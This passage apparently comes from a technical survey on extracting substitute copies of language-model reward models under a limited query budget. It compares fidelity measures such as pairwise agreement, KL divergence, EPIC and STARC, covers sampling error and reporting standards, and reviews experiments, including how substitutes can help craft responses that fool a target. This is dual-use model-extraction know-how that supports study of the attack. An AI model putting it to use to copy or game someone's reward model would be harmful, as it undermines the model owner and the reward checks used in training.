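Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took the second route and measured agreement before and after training. Their gold-and-proxy experiment tested a way of training language models that allows for errors in the reward model. The target was a public reward model built on the language model DeBERTa-v3-large. The substitute started as another public reward model, from the OpenAssistant project, with about 184 million parameters. Before any training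 on the target's answers, it agreed with the target on 73.6% of 5,000 held-out pairs.

The researchers then sampled 20,000 pairs of responses, scored both responses in each pair with the target, and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. After one epoch with the pairwise logistic loss, agreement rose to 85.7%. They held back some of the pairs for validation and do not report how many remained for training. They kept only the order of the target's scores, so the experiment does not show how well soft labels or regression would have worked with the same queries.

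The finished substitute beat chance by 35.7 points, and 23.6 of those came from the starting model. An extractor who begins with an existing reward model should report its agreement with the target before training, because otherwise readers will credit the queries with the whole improvement over chance. The substitute may also keep its original preferences where the target's answers give little guidance, and someone using it to inspect the target could mistake those preferences for the target's.

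Wang and colleagues also report 95.2% agreement for a larger proxy with about 435 million parameters. They never trained this proxy on the target's answers. It is another OpenAssistant reward model, which they used unchanged. It shares its pretrained base, DeBERTa-v3-large, with the target, while the smaller proxy uses the smaller DeBERTa-v3-base, and its developers may have used some of the same preference data as the target's. Any of these similarities could explain the high agreement, so we can't attribute it to size. Still, this public model matched the target more closely with no training queries than the less similar proxy did after training on up to 20,000 comparisons.

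Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) also ran a gold-and-proxy experiment in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They built substitutes from three general language models in the Pythia family by replacing each model's output layer with a new scalar layer. The resulting substitutes had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. After some initial training on instructions with example answers, they learned from a 7-billion-parameter target that had labelled two responses to each of 46,000 prompts. The substitutes reached between 60% and 75% accuracy on validation pairs, but Coste and colleagues do not break this range down by size.

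| | Wang and colleagues | Coste and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Reward model built on DeBERTa-v3-large | Reward model with 7 billion parameters |
| Starting model | Existing reward model, 184 million parameters | General language models, 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters |
| Prompts | Conversations with an assistant | Written instructions |
| Labelled comparisons | 20,000, including validation | 46,000 |
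| Epochs | 1 | 5 |
| Deliberate label errors | None | None or 25% |
| Match to the target's labels | 85.7% | 60% to 75% |

The table does not show that 20,000 comparisons can make a better copy than 46,000, because almost everything else differs too, including the head start that Wang and colleagues' substitute had. Label errors are a particular problem because Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels in one version of their dataset, to imitate disagreement among people, and do not say which version the 60% to 75% refers to. If they reversed the validation labels as well, even a perfect copy of the target would have scored 75%, and a score of 60% would mean 70% agreement with the target's real choices.

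The test pairs may also differ in difficulty. Suppose a substitute matches the target on 95% of clear pairs and 50% of nearly tied pairs. Its overall agreement is 90.5% if a tenth of the test pairs are nearly tied, and 72.5% if half are.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the substitute's size on fidelity. Coste and colleagues varied size while holding the data fixed, but they reported how well language models performed after optimisation against each substitute, rather than fidelity. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma did better on RewardBench than the 1-billion-parameter Llama, but the target was also a Gemma model, so either size or family resemblance could explain the difference.

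For image classifiers, *Attackers Can Do Better* found that the substitute's architecture and starting weights mattered most when queries were few. With 1,000 queries to a small target, SimpleNet, a substitute with the same architecture and random starting weights reached 50.4% fidelity, while a larger, pretrained ResNet-18 reached 81.3%. With 45,000 queries, they reached 90.6% and 91.7%. The two substitutes differed in both architecture and pretraining, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects. Among the pretrained networks, the larger ResNet-34 had lower fidelity than ResNet-18 at 1,000 queries but higher fidelity at 45,000.

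A small query budget also affects how much of the starting model to retrain. According to *Beyond RLHF*, it is usually enough to train a small network on top of a language model with fixed weights. This takes little compute, and having fewer trainable weights makes the substitute less able to memorise the training pairs. However, the substitute can then use only distinctions that the language model already makes.

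Even good substitutes may copy a target's mistakes poorly. In the image experiments, a pretrained ResNet-34 trained on 45,000 answers from a target of the same design matched 98% of the target's correct predictions but only 51% of its incorrect ones. A reward model's mistakes may be easier to copy when they follow a simple rule, such as a preference for longer responses, because a few hundred comparisons could contain many examples of the same mistake. The substitute has no such pattern to generalise from when the target misjudges a single unusual response.

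## Measuring how closely the substitute matches

Pairwise agreement, the usual measure of fidelity, shows only whether the substitute and the target rank a pair of responses in the same order. Other measures also compare the size of the score differences, or test only whether both models choose the same best response. A substitute can do well on some of these measures and badly on others.

In the earlier example, the target scores response A at 2.5, B at 1.5, C at 1.0 and D at −2.0. Suppose a substitute scores them at 1.0, 2.0, 0.5 and −1.5. It ranks B above A but otherwise keeps the target's order.

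### The formulas

Write *R* for the target's reward and *R̂* for the substitute's. Over *N* held-out pairs of responses *a* and *b* to a prompt *q*, pairwise agreement is

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(\hat R(q_i,a_i)-\hat R(q_i,b_i)\big) = \operatorname{sign}\big(R(q_i,a_i)-R(q_i,b_i)\big)\Big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the signs match and 0 if they don't. It is the formula that Oliynyk and colleagues give for the fidelity of a copied classifier, with the choice between two responses in place of the predicted class. In the example, the models agree on five of six pairs, or 83%. An error on two responses that the target scores 0.01 apart costs as much as an error on two that it scores five points apart.

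KL divergence compares the preference probabilities instead. If the target prefers the first response with probability *p* and the substitute does so with probability *p̂*, the divergence on that pair is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = p\ln\frac{p}{\hat p} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\hat p}$$

The KL divergence on a pair equals the soft-label loss minus the lowest value that loss can take on the pair, so an exact copy scores zero. In the example, the average over the six pairs is 0.12, and the reversed pair accounts for nearly two thirds of the total. Unlike agreement, KL divergence depends on the scale of the substitute's scores. Doubling every score would keep the order the same but raise the average to 0.27. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists calibration (whether the stated probabilities are right) among the things to check in a reward model trained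 on comparisons, along with held-out accuracy and the behaviour that results from using the model.

Correlations describe all the responses to a prompt together. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Without ties it equals 2*F* − 1, so it adds nothing to agreement measured on the same pairs. Spearman's version correlates the ranks, which penalises a response more heavily the further it has moved. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves:

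$$\rho = \frac{\sum_a (R_a-\bar R)(\hat R_a-\bar{\hat R})}{\sqrt{\sum_a (R_a-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_a (\hat R_a-\bar{\hat R})^2}}$$

The bars denote each model's mean score over the responses to the prompt. In the example, ρ is 0.88, mainly because both models score D far below the rest. For A, B and C alone, ρ is 0.14.

For best-of-N selection, the natural measure is the share of prompts on which both models give their highest score to the same response. A random choice among *N* responses matches the target's choice 1/*N* of the time. In the example, the substitute picks B where the target would pick A, which loses one point on the target's scale. The size of the loss is also worth reporting, because a wrong choice between two nearly equal responses does little harm. The order below the top response does not affect this measure, but it matters if the top response becomes unavailable. *Quantifying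 Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the true order is A, B, C and the learned order is A, C, B. The learned reward leads to the right choice while A is available, but to C, the worst choice, when it is not.

| Measure | Value in the example | Answers it needs from the target | What it leaves out, besides level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 83% | Hard labels | Size of gaps |
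| KL divergence | 0.12 | Soft labels or scores | Nothing about the pair |
| Kendall correlation | 0.67 | Hard labels for all pairs | Size of gaps |
| Spearman correlation | 0.80 | Full ranking | Size of gaps |
| Pearson correlation | 0.88 | Score gaps or scores | Scale |
| Same best response | No | Top choice | Size of gaps and order of the rest |

None of these measures detects a constant added to every score for a prompt, so anyone who applies a threshold also has to compare the raw scores. In the example, the raw scores differ by 0.75 points on average.

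### EPIC and STARC

Researchers who train agents on tasks with many steps, such as steering through a maze, also need to compare reward functions, and training an agent on each one is slow. Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance that needs no training, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. In their setting a reward *R(s, a, s′)* depends on the current state, the action and the next state. Some changes to it never affect which behaviour is best. One is to multiply every reward by a positive number. Another is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. EPIC cancels the shaping first:

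$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. EPIC then correlates the two corrected rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts the result to a distance:

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

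Most of the correction falls away for a reward model that scores one response to one prompt. This takes four assumptions:

- the prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and the episode then ends;
- the reward depends only on the prompt and the response;
- nothing after the response earns a reward, so γ can be set to 0;
- the random actions for each prompt come from the same distribution as the test responses to that prompt.

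What remains is the score minus the prompt's mean score:

$$C(R)(q,a) = R(q,a) - \mathbb{E}_{A\mid q}\big[R(q,A)\big]$$

A per-prompt constant, which comparisons can't reveal, therefore has no effect on the distance.

The last assumption departs from EPIC's definition, which draws actions from the same distribution regardless of the state. Taken literally, that would mean scoring responses unrelated to their prompts, such as a soup recipe given in answer to a programming question. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raised a similar objection, that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. It introduced a variant, DARD, that accounts for which transitions can follow one another.

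*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) skips the correction and computes EPIC for its goal-based tasks directly from the correlation of the raw rewards, because adding a constant to either side does not change the correlation. This shortcut fails with many prompts, because each prompt can have a different constant. Suppose two models give each prompt the same mean score, those means have a standard deviation of 3, and within each prompt the models' scores are unrelated with a standard deviation of 1. The raw correlation over all responses is 0.9, but pairwise agreement within prompts is 50%. Gleave and colleagues prove a general version of this for the correlation of whole-episode rewards. When episodes have different starting states, shaping alone can push the distance between any two rewards towards 0 or 1.

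After subtracting the means, we still have to choose how to combine prompts. EPIC pools all the corrected scores, so prompts with widely spread scores affect the result most. Suppose one prompt's scores have a standard deviation of 5 in both models and a correlation of 0.95, while another's have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0. The pooled correlation is 0.91, but the average correlation is 0.48. The average is more informative for someone who will choose a response to every prompt.

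EPIC also satisfies the triangle inequality. Gleave and colleagues point out that a benchmark's designers can therefore query an expensive reward function a limited number of times, fit a proxy within a known distance of it, and evaluate other models against the proxy, which amounts to extraction. If the proxy is at distance 0.1 from the target (ρ = 0.98) and another model is at 0.2 from the proxy (ρ = 0.92), that model is at most 0.3 from the target, so its correlation with the target is only guaranteed to be at least 0.82.

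In the maze experiments, agents earned more when the learned reward was closer to the true reward. A reward function fitted to the true scores was at a distance of 0.036 from the true reward, and one fitted to comparisons was at 0.069. Agents trained on these two earned −5.47 and −5.57, against −5.19 for agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on two other learned rewards, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, earned −27.3 and −30.7.

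Gleave and colleagues also prove that the EPIC distance limits regret, which is the reward lost by optimising for the wrong function. Their bound is a multiple of the distance, but it grows with how much more often the optimised behaviour produces a response than the test distribution does. The bound is therefore not a practical guarantee for language models. If the response the substitute scores highest for a prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in the test set, a distance of 0.1 gives a bound of at least 1.6 million times the typical size of the target's reward.

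In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) also objected to the form of the bound. It scales with the overall size of the reward, so adding 1,000 to every score would inflate it without changing how behaviours rank. They measure regret as a share of the difference between the best and worst results any behaviour could achieve, and they prove that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on regret in this sense. STARC (standardised reward comparison) metrics give both. A STARC metric corrects each reward for changes that don't affect the ranking of behaviours, divides it by its size, and measures the distance between the results. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all behaviours the same way.

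In tests on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small artificial environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC's distance, 0.782 for DARD's, and 0.856 for the comparable STARC metric. STARC's advantage should not carry over to single responses. The main correction tested subtracts the average reward that a fixed policy would earn from the current state. With one prompt, one response, and the language model as the policy, that average is again the prompt's mean score. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the STARC value is then exactly twice the EPIC value.

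The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers such distances particularly suitable when a dataset contains the true rewards. In extraction, the target's scores serve as the true rewards, if the interface returns them. Both models should score the same responses, because estimating each model's prompt means from separate responses adds noise. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0.

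### From correlation to agreement

Studies that report a correlation and studies that report pairwise agreement can be compared under one assumption: that the two models' scores for responses to the same prompt are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ. Take two independent responses. Let *X* be the target's score difference and *Y* the substitute's, each divided by its standard deviation. Then

$$Y = \rho X + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$$

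where *Z* is independent of *X* and has the same distribution. Plot *X* and *Z* as a point in the plane, and every direction from the origin is equally likely. The sign of *X* changes across one line through the origin and the sign of *Y* across another, and the angle between the lines is arccos ρ. The models disagree in the two wedges between the lines, which take up a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of all directions. Agreement is therefore

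$$F = 1-\frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

| Correlation within a prompt | EPIC distance | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 86% |
| 0.95 | 0.16 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 95% |

The EPIC column assumes that every prompt has the same correlation. Agreement approaches 100% only when the correlation is almost perfect, and 99% would take a correlation of 0.9995. By this conversion, the substitute that Wang and colleagues trained on up to 20,000 comparisons rose from a correlation of about 0.68 with its target to about 0.90.

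Converting correlation to agreement can give a badly wrong result when a few responses score far below the rest. Suppose a tenth of responses are broken and both models score those 10 points lower. Apart from that shared drop, the two models' scores are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is 0.9, for which the formula gives 86% agreement. The models actually agree on about 59% of pairs, because they agree reliably only when exactly one response in the pair is broken.

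### What changes the number without changing the substitute

Ties change both the highest possible score and the score expected from guessing. If the target ties on 20% of pairs and the substitute never does, counting ties as errors caps agreement at 80% and lowers the chance level to 40%. Excluding ties restores the usual 100% and 50%. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) broke ties at random when their gold model scored two responses equally. Even an exact copy of the target would match those labels only half the time.

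Judges that can answer "first", "second" or "tie" have a different chance level again. A uniform guess matches a third of the answers. If the target's answers split 45%, 45% and 10%, a guesser with the same proportions matches 41.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{F - F_{\text{chance}}}{1-F_{\text{chance}}}$$

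An agreement of 85% on two-way choices gives a kappa of 0.70. On the three-way answers above, 70% gives 0.49.

The choice of test pairs can matter more than any of this. Under the Gaussian assumption, a substitute with a correlation of 0.9 agrees with the target on 58% of pairs whose target scores differ by 0.1 standard deviations of the score differences, on 85% at 0.5, and on 98% at 1. An extractor who pairs a strong language model's responses with a weak one's will get mostly wide gaps, which inflates the average agreement. If the target returns scores or probabilities, the extractor can easily report agreement separately for narrow and wide gaps.

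A substitute can also have high average agreement with its target and still misrank the best responses. Sixteen responses to a prompt form 120 pairs. A substitute that only swaps the top two agrees with the target on 119 of them (99.2%) but never picks the target's top-ranked response. One that puts the target's worst response first and keeps the other fifteen in order still agrees on 105 pairs (87.5%), yet it would choose the worst response every time if used to pick the best of sixteen. That case is extreme, but pairwise agreement alone cannot rule it out.

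A substitute that agrees with its target on one set of prompts and responses may not agree on another. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function that matched the true reward everywhere in their maze except near one spot, which it rewarded more than the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on random movements and 0.00005 on an expert's movements, which never went near the spot. But agents trained on it earned −30.4, about as bad as the result with the worst learned reward. The problem was visible only on a test set that mixed random and expert movements, where the distance was 0.397. Gleave and colleagues conclude that nothing can be predicted from a black-box test about cases it did not include.

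Changing only the source of the responses can change a result. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), InternLM2-7B-Reward scored a correct response above an incorrect one 66% of the time when Gemma 2 9B wrote the responses and 57% of the time when Claude 3 Haiku did. The study also found that, for all but one of its metrics, a lower quantile of a reward model's results was a better guide than a higher one to how people rated the language models trained with that reward model. Both findings concern accuracy, not fidelity, but they are a reason to report how closely a substitute matches its target on its weakest kind of prompt as well as on average.

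Someone who wants to find responses that fool the target needs a different test, which Oliynyk and colleagues call transferability. It measures what share of the inputs altered to fool the substitute also fool the target. For a reward model, one could edit responses to raise the substitute's score without improving them, then count how often the target's score rises too. The result depends heavily on the size of the edits. In twelve image papers that measured transferability, the maximum change to an image ranged from 0.01 to 0.90, so their results aren't comparable.

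### Sampling error and the noise ceiling

With *n* independent test pairs, the 95% interval around a measured agreement *F* is roughly

$$F \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{n}}$$

At 85% agreement, the 95% margin of error is ±7.0 points for 100 test pairs, ±2.2 for 1,000 and ±0.7 for 10,000. Testing therefore takes up a large share of a small query budget. An extractor who sets aside 200 of 1,000 comparisons for testing still can't reliably tell 82% agreement from 88%.

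Pairs that share a prompt are not independent. The six comparisons among four responses tend to be right or wrong together. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 such pairs give about as much precision as 500 independent ones, and the interval widens to ±3.1 points. The usual remedy is to bootstrap by prompt, recomputing the agreement many times on prompts drawn at random with replacement and keeping each prompt's pairs together.

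When two substitutes are tested on the same pairs, their difference can be measured more precisely than by comparing their separate intervals, because only pairs that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect it. Suppose they score 85% and 87% on 1,000 independent pairs. If the better one alone is right on 40 pairs and the other alone is right on 20, the difference is 2 ± 1.5 points. If those counts are 110 and 90, the difference is 2 ± 2.8 points, which could easily be due to chance.

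When a target samples its answers, even an exact copy will disagree with some of them. In the noisy condition of the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, 33.6% of the sampled labels differed from the gold model's noise-free choice. An exact copy that always made the noise-free choice would therefore match 66.4% of the labels. A copy that sampled its own answers with the right probabilities would do no better, and could match as few as 55%.

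An outsider can estimate the ceiling by querying the target twice on the same pairs. If it repeats its answer on 80% of them, the ceiling for an exact copy is between 80% and 89%. It is 80% if the target always gives the same answer on most pairs and answers the rest at random, and 89% if its answers are equally noisy on every pair. Repeating each pair more times narrows the range, and the majority answer is a better test label than a single one. Repetition measures only random noise, not the limit that cycles and order effects place on a scalar substitute.

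Correcting for label noise afterwards gives too high a figure for the substitute's agreement with the noise-free choices, because sampled labels flip most often on close pairs, which are also the pairs a substitute is most likely to get wrong. The correction is (*F* − *f*)/(1 − 2*f*), where *F* is the measured agreement and *f* is the fraction of labels flipped, and it is correct if the flips are independent of the substitute's errors. With 33.6% of labels flipped, it would raise a measured 60% to 80%.

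### A minimal reporting standard

None of the three measures that Oliynyk and colleagues track (accuracy, fidelity and transferability) appears in all 47 of the image-classifier papers they reviewed. They recommend reporting both accuracy and fidelity, and giving the target's own accuracy for comparison. For a substitute reward model, a reader needs at least the following to interpret a fidelity figure:

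- the query budget in scores or comparisons, with the answers used for training, validation and testing listed separately;
- where the test prompts and responses came from, and whether they resemble the text the substitute will score in use;
- pairwise agreement before and after training, with the number of prompts and pairs and an interval that allows for pairs sharing a prompt;
- how ties were counted, the chance level, and how often the target repeats its own answer;
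- agreement on close pairs and on clear ones, if the target's answers allow the distinction;
- for best-of-N use, how often the two models choose the same response at the intended *N*, and how much target score the substitute's choices lose;
- for uses that depend on the size of score differences, the average correlation within a prompt, or KL divergence if the probabilities matter.

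## How agreement falls as the budget is cut

For a simple kind of reward and randomly chosen queries, statisticians have worked out how quickly the error shrinks as the number of answers grows. There are fewer experiments on real reward models, and the main ones measure something other than pairwise agreement. For a fine-tuned language model, we can therefore still only estimate how much agreement an extractor would lose by making a quarter of the planned queries.

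### When the reward is a weighted sum

Suppose the target's reward is a weighted sum of *d* features of the prompt and response:

$$R(q,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(q,a)$$

Here φ is the list of features and θ the list of weights. If the features were length, politeness and number of factual errors, *d* would be 3. The extractor can compute the features, so it only has to learn the weights. With a language model, φ could be the numbers that feed the output layer, and learning θ would mean training a new output layer while the rest of the model stays fixed.

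Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed this case for labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, so that the target sometimes picks the lower-scoring response. The extractor fits the weights to *n* comparisons with the pairwise logistic loss. Write *D*ᵢ for the target's score difference on the *i*-th pair and *D̂*ᵢ for the substitute's. Leaving out a small regularisation term, their bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

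$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat D_i - D_i\big)^2} \;\le\; \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The left side is the typical error in the substitute's score differences, and *C* is a constant. The right side is proportional to the square root of *d*/*n*, so halving the error takes four times as many queries. A matching lower bound rules out a faster rate in general.

The factor γ depends on how strong the target's preferences can be. It equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the target prefers the higher-scoring of two responses when their scores differ by the most the bound allows. If that maximum difference is 1, γ is 0.20. If it is 5, γ is 0.0066 and the bound is about 30 times larger, because when the target almost always makes the same choice, its choices give little information about the size of the difference.

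An error in a score difference reverses the order of two responses only if it is larger than the gap between their scores, so disagreements occur mostly on close pairs. Suppose the substitute's error is independent of the target's score difference and has a standard deviation ε times as large. Under the Gaussian assumption used earlier to convert correlation to agreement, the two models then disagree on a fraction arctan(ε)/π of pairs, which is 14.8% for ε = 0.5 and 7.8% for ε = 0.25. Halving the score error therefore roughly halves the disagreement, so disagreement also falls with the square root of the number of queries.

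The bound applies only to pairs like those the extractor queried. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which choosing the response with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many comparisons the extractor has. They address this by lowering the scores of responses that the comparisons cover poorly.

They also consider targets that rank several responses at once. If the extractor splits each ranking into pairs, the bound shrinks as the number of rankings grows, but more pairs per ranking do not tighten it. The bound is only an upper limit, so the extra pairs may help in practice, but it is a reason not to count six comparisons from one ranking as six independent queries.

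### When the answers contain no noise

A dedicated reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so the choices derived from its scores contain no random errors. The target then scores *a* higher than *b* whenever θ · (φ(*q*,*a*) − φ(*q*,*b*)) is positive. Each pair is a point in *d*-dimensional space, and a flat boundary through the origin separates the pairs whose first response scores higher from those whose second response does. The extractor needs a boundary that puts every training pair on the correct side.

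With two features, the boundary is a line, and each answer rules out the lines that put that pair on the wrong side. The remaining lines lie in a narrow wedge around the true one, between the nearest training points. Kontorovich and Larsen (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, prove that after *n* comparisons even the worst remaining line disagrees with the target on at most 2/(*n* + 1) of pairs on average, or 0.2% when *n* is 1,000.

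With more features, the disagreement of any boundary that fits the training pairs is at most of order *d* ln(*n*/*d*)/*n*. Kontorovich and Larsen show that, with three or more features, the disagreement reaches this order for some distributions of pairs. In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, Hanneke (2015) removes the logarithm with a carefully designed learning method, which reduces the disagreement to order *d*/*n*.

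| Share of the queries kept | Disagreement with Bradley–Terry noise | Disagreement without noise, ignoring the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.4 times as high | 2 times as high |
| One quarter | 2 times as high | 4 times as high |
| One tenth | 3.2 times as high | 10 times as high |

An extractor with noise-free answers reaches high agreement with far fewer queries, but loses proportionally more when the budget is cut.

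Random errors slow learning most when they fall on close pairs, because those pairs fix the position of the boundary. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the answer on a nearly tied pair is almost a coin toss. *Near-Optimal Bounds for Learning Gaussian Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (2023) deals with errors that are equally likely on every pair, however wide the gap. With Gaussian features, such errors raise the number of labels required but in principle preserve the faster rate, but the paper's efficient algorithm can need as many labels as the slower rate implies.

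The square root can return even without noise. If the substitute's features can't express the target's reward exactly, no boundary fits every training pair. Suppose the best one misranks a share τ of them. Its disagreement on new pairs can then differ from τ by an amount of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau\, d \ln(e/\tau)}{n}}$$

and Kontorovich and Larsen prove that this standard bound is tight too. A substitute built on a different language model from the target's is probably in this position.

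### Why a fine-tuned language model does not fit the theory

These results assume that the extractor already has the right features, but a fine-tuned language model learns its features as it trains. Zhu and colleagues note that their example, OpenAI's language model InstructGPT, did so, and that they hold the features fixed to simplify the analysis.

Once the features can change, it is no longer clear what *d* should be. Counting every parameter makes the bounds useless. The substitute that Wang and colleagues trained has about 184 million parameters and learned from at most 20,000 comparisons, so *d*/*n* would be at least 9,200. The substitute still agreed with its target on 85.7% of pairs, because pretraining had already made some ways of scoring text much easier to learn than others. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful text usually occupy only a small part of the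 available space, which would make the effective *d* much smaller. However, an extractor can't determine the effective *d* from the model in advance.

Training also stops before it reaches the best possible weights, and the prompts an extractor can collect may differ from those the substitute will later score. So although the theory provides two slopes to compare with measured results, it doesn't predict how many queries an extractor needs.

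### The experiment with a gold reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a language model optimises against an imperfect reward model. Aouad and colleagues later based their own experiment on this gold-and-proxy setup. The target was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. The substitutes were GPT-3-style language models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, each modified to output a single number.

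A language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the researchers labeled the response that the target scored higher as the preferred one. They had tried sampling labels from the target's probabilities, but this gave noisier results. They generated 100,000 comparisons, kept 10,000 for testing, and trained on up to 90,000.

Below about 2,000 comparisons, substitutes of every size had a loss barely better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger ones did not need substantially fewer comparisons to cross this threshold. Gao and colleagues note that some of their other internal results contradict this finding, so it may be specific to the setup.

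Another experiment tested whether the small datasets failed only because they gave the substitute too few training steps. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons take as many steps as one pass over 8,000, but the test losses in the table are very different. Guessing would give a loss of 0.693.

| Distinct comparisons | Passes | Loss | Highest agreement possible with calibrated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
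| 2,000 | 1 | 0.686 | 56% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.684 | 57% |
| 8,000 | 1 | 0.655 | 64% |

The last column gives agreement calculated from average loss, not measured directly. Each figure is the highest agreement a substitute with that loss could have if its probabilities are calibrated, so the true figure could be lower. This is because, among calibrated models with the same agreement, the one that is equally confident about every pair has the highest average loss.

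Agreement could also be higher than the loss implies if the probabilities are not calibrated. A substitute whose scores are all too close together has a loss near 0.693 even if it orders most pairs correctly. But poor calibration is unlikely to fully explain the loss here. Gao and colleagues also had the substitutes choose the best of many responses, which doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, and below the threshold the chosen responses were hardly better than random ones. The substitutes evidently learned little about the order of responses from the small datasets.

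The figure of 2,000 queries is specific to this experiment, not a general minimum. All the substitutes started as general language models of the GPT-3 generation, some of them tiny. An extractor who starts with an existing reward model can be well above chance before the first query; Wang and colleagues started at 73.6%. Sun and colleagues use a low budget of far fewer than 2,000 queries against prompted judges.

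Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2026. Their target, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, has 70 billion parameters, and their substitutes are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The largest dataset has 300,000 comparisons but covers only 1,000 prompts, with 300 pairs each. Under their scaling law, the reward that a language model gains by optimising against the substitute grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Pairwise agreement could follow a different curve.

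Combining the separate agreement figures from Wang, Liu, Coste and their colleagues doesn't produce a curve either, because differences between their experiments hide any effect of the budget.

Learning curves measured against human labels don't show how closely a substitute matches its target at a given query budget. People disagree with one another, so even an excellent reward model matches only some of their choices. Such a curve levels off partly because of this disagreement, and would make a consistent target look harder to copy than it is.

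### Fidelity curves for image classifiers

Jagielski and colleagues and *Attackers Can Do Better* each measure fidelity directly for image classifiers at a small and a large query budget, which is enough to estimate roughly how fast fidelity falls as the budget shrinks.

| Substitute | Queries | Disagreement | Reduction | Reduction with an inverse-square-root decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, ordinary training | 250 to 4,000 | 46.4% to 12.6% | 3.7 times | 4 times |
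| SimpleNet, random starting weights | 1,000 to 45,000 | 49.6% to 9.4% | 5.3 times | 6.7 times |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 1,000 to 45,000 | 18.7% to 8.3% | 2.3 times | 6.7 times |

For the first two substitutes, disagreement falls roughly as the inverse square root of the number of queries. None of the substitutes comes near the faster rate for noise-free answers, which would have reduced disagreement by a factor of 16 or 45. The pretrained substitute disagreed much less at the smallest budget and improved more slowly with more queries. Cutting the budget from 45,000 queries to 1,000 raised its disagreement by about 10 points, compared with 40 for SimpleNet. A substitute reward model that starts as a pretrained language model probably behaves more like the pretrained ResNet-18 than like the others, but two measurements per curve can't show whether ResNet-18's disagreement fell slowly throughout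 or had already levelled off.

Raj and Varma (2024), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, tested a case close to the linear setting. Their substitute was ViT-L/16, a large image model pretrained on 14 million images, and they trained only its final layer, on 5,000 hard labels including 500 for validation. One target was the same pretrained model with a final layer trained for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The substitute already had this target's features and had to learn only the final layer's weights, and it reached 94.3% agreement. It reached 73.2% agreement with a target built in the same way on the smaller ResNet-18, which has different features.

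Target accuracy is another possible explanation besides unfamiliar features, because errors are harder to predict than correct answers. The ViT-L/16 target was right on 97.6% of test images and the ResNet-18 target on 80.7%. When Raj and Varma trained all the layers of ResNet-18, the target's accuracy rose to 96.5% and the same substitute agreed with it on 90.9% of images. A ResNet-18 substitute agreed with the weaker ResNet-18 target on only 69.4% of images, so sharing features did not guarantee high agreement.

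The ViT-L/16 substitute was more accurate than that weaker target (83.0% against 80.7%), though the two disagreed on more than a quarter of the images. The substitute had learned to recognise the objects without learning the target's mistakes. A reward model with unusual preferences could be hard to copy for the same reason, while one that mostly rewards answers any pretrained language model would rate as good would be easy to copy.

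Raj and Varma also varied the budget from 2,000 to 20,000 queries, using targets that classify indoor scenes and a somewhat smaller substitute, ViT-B/16. The substitute agreed more with targets of its own family than with ResNet targets at every budget, and the gap grew with more queries, so extra queries helped more when the substitute was well suited to the target.

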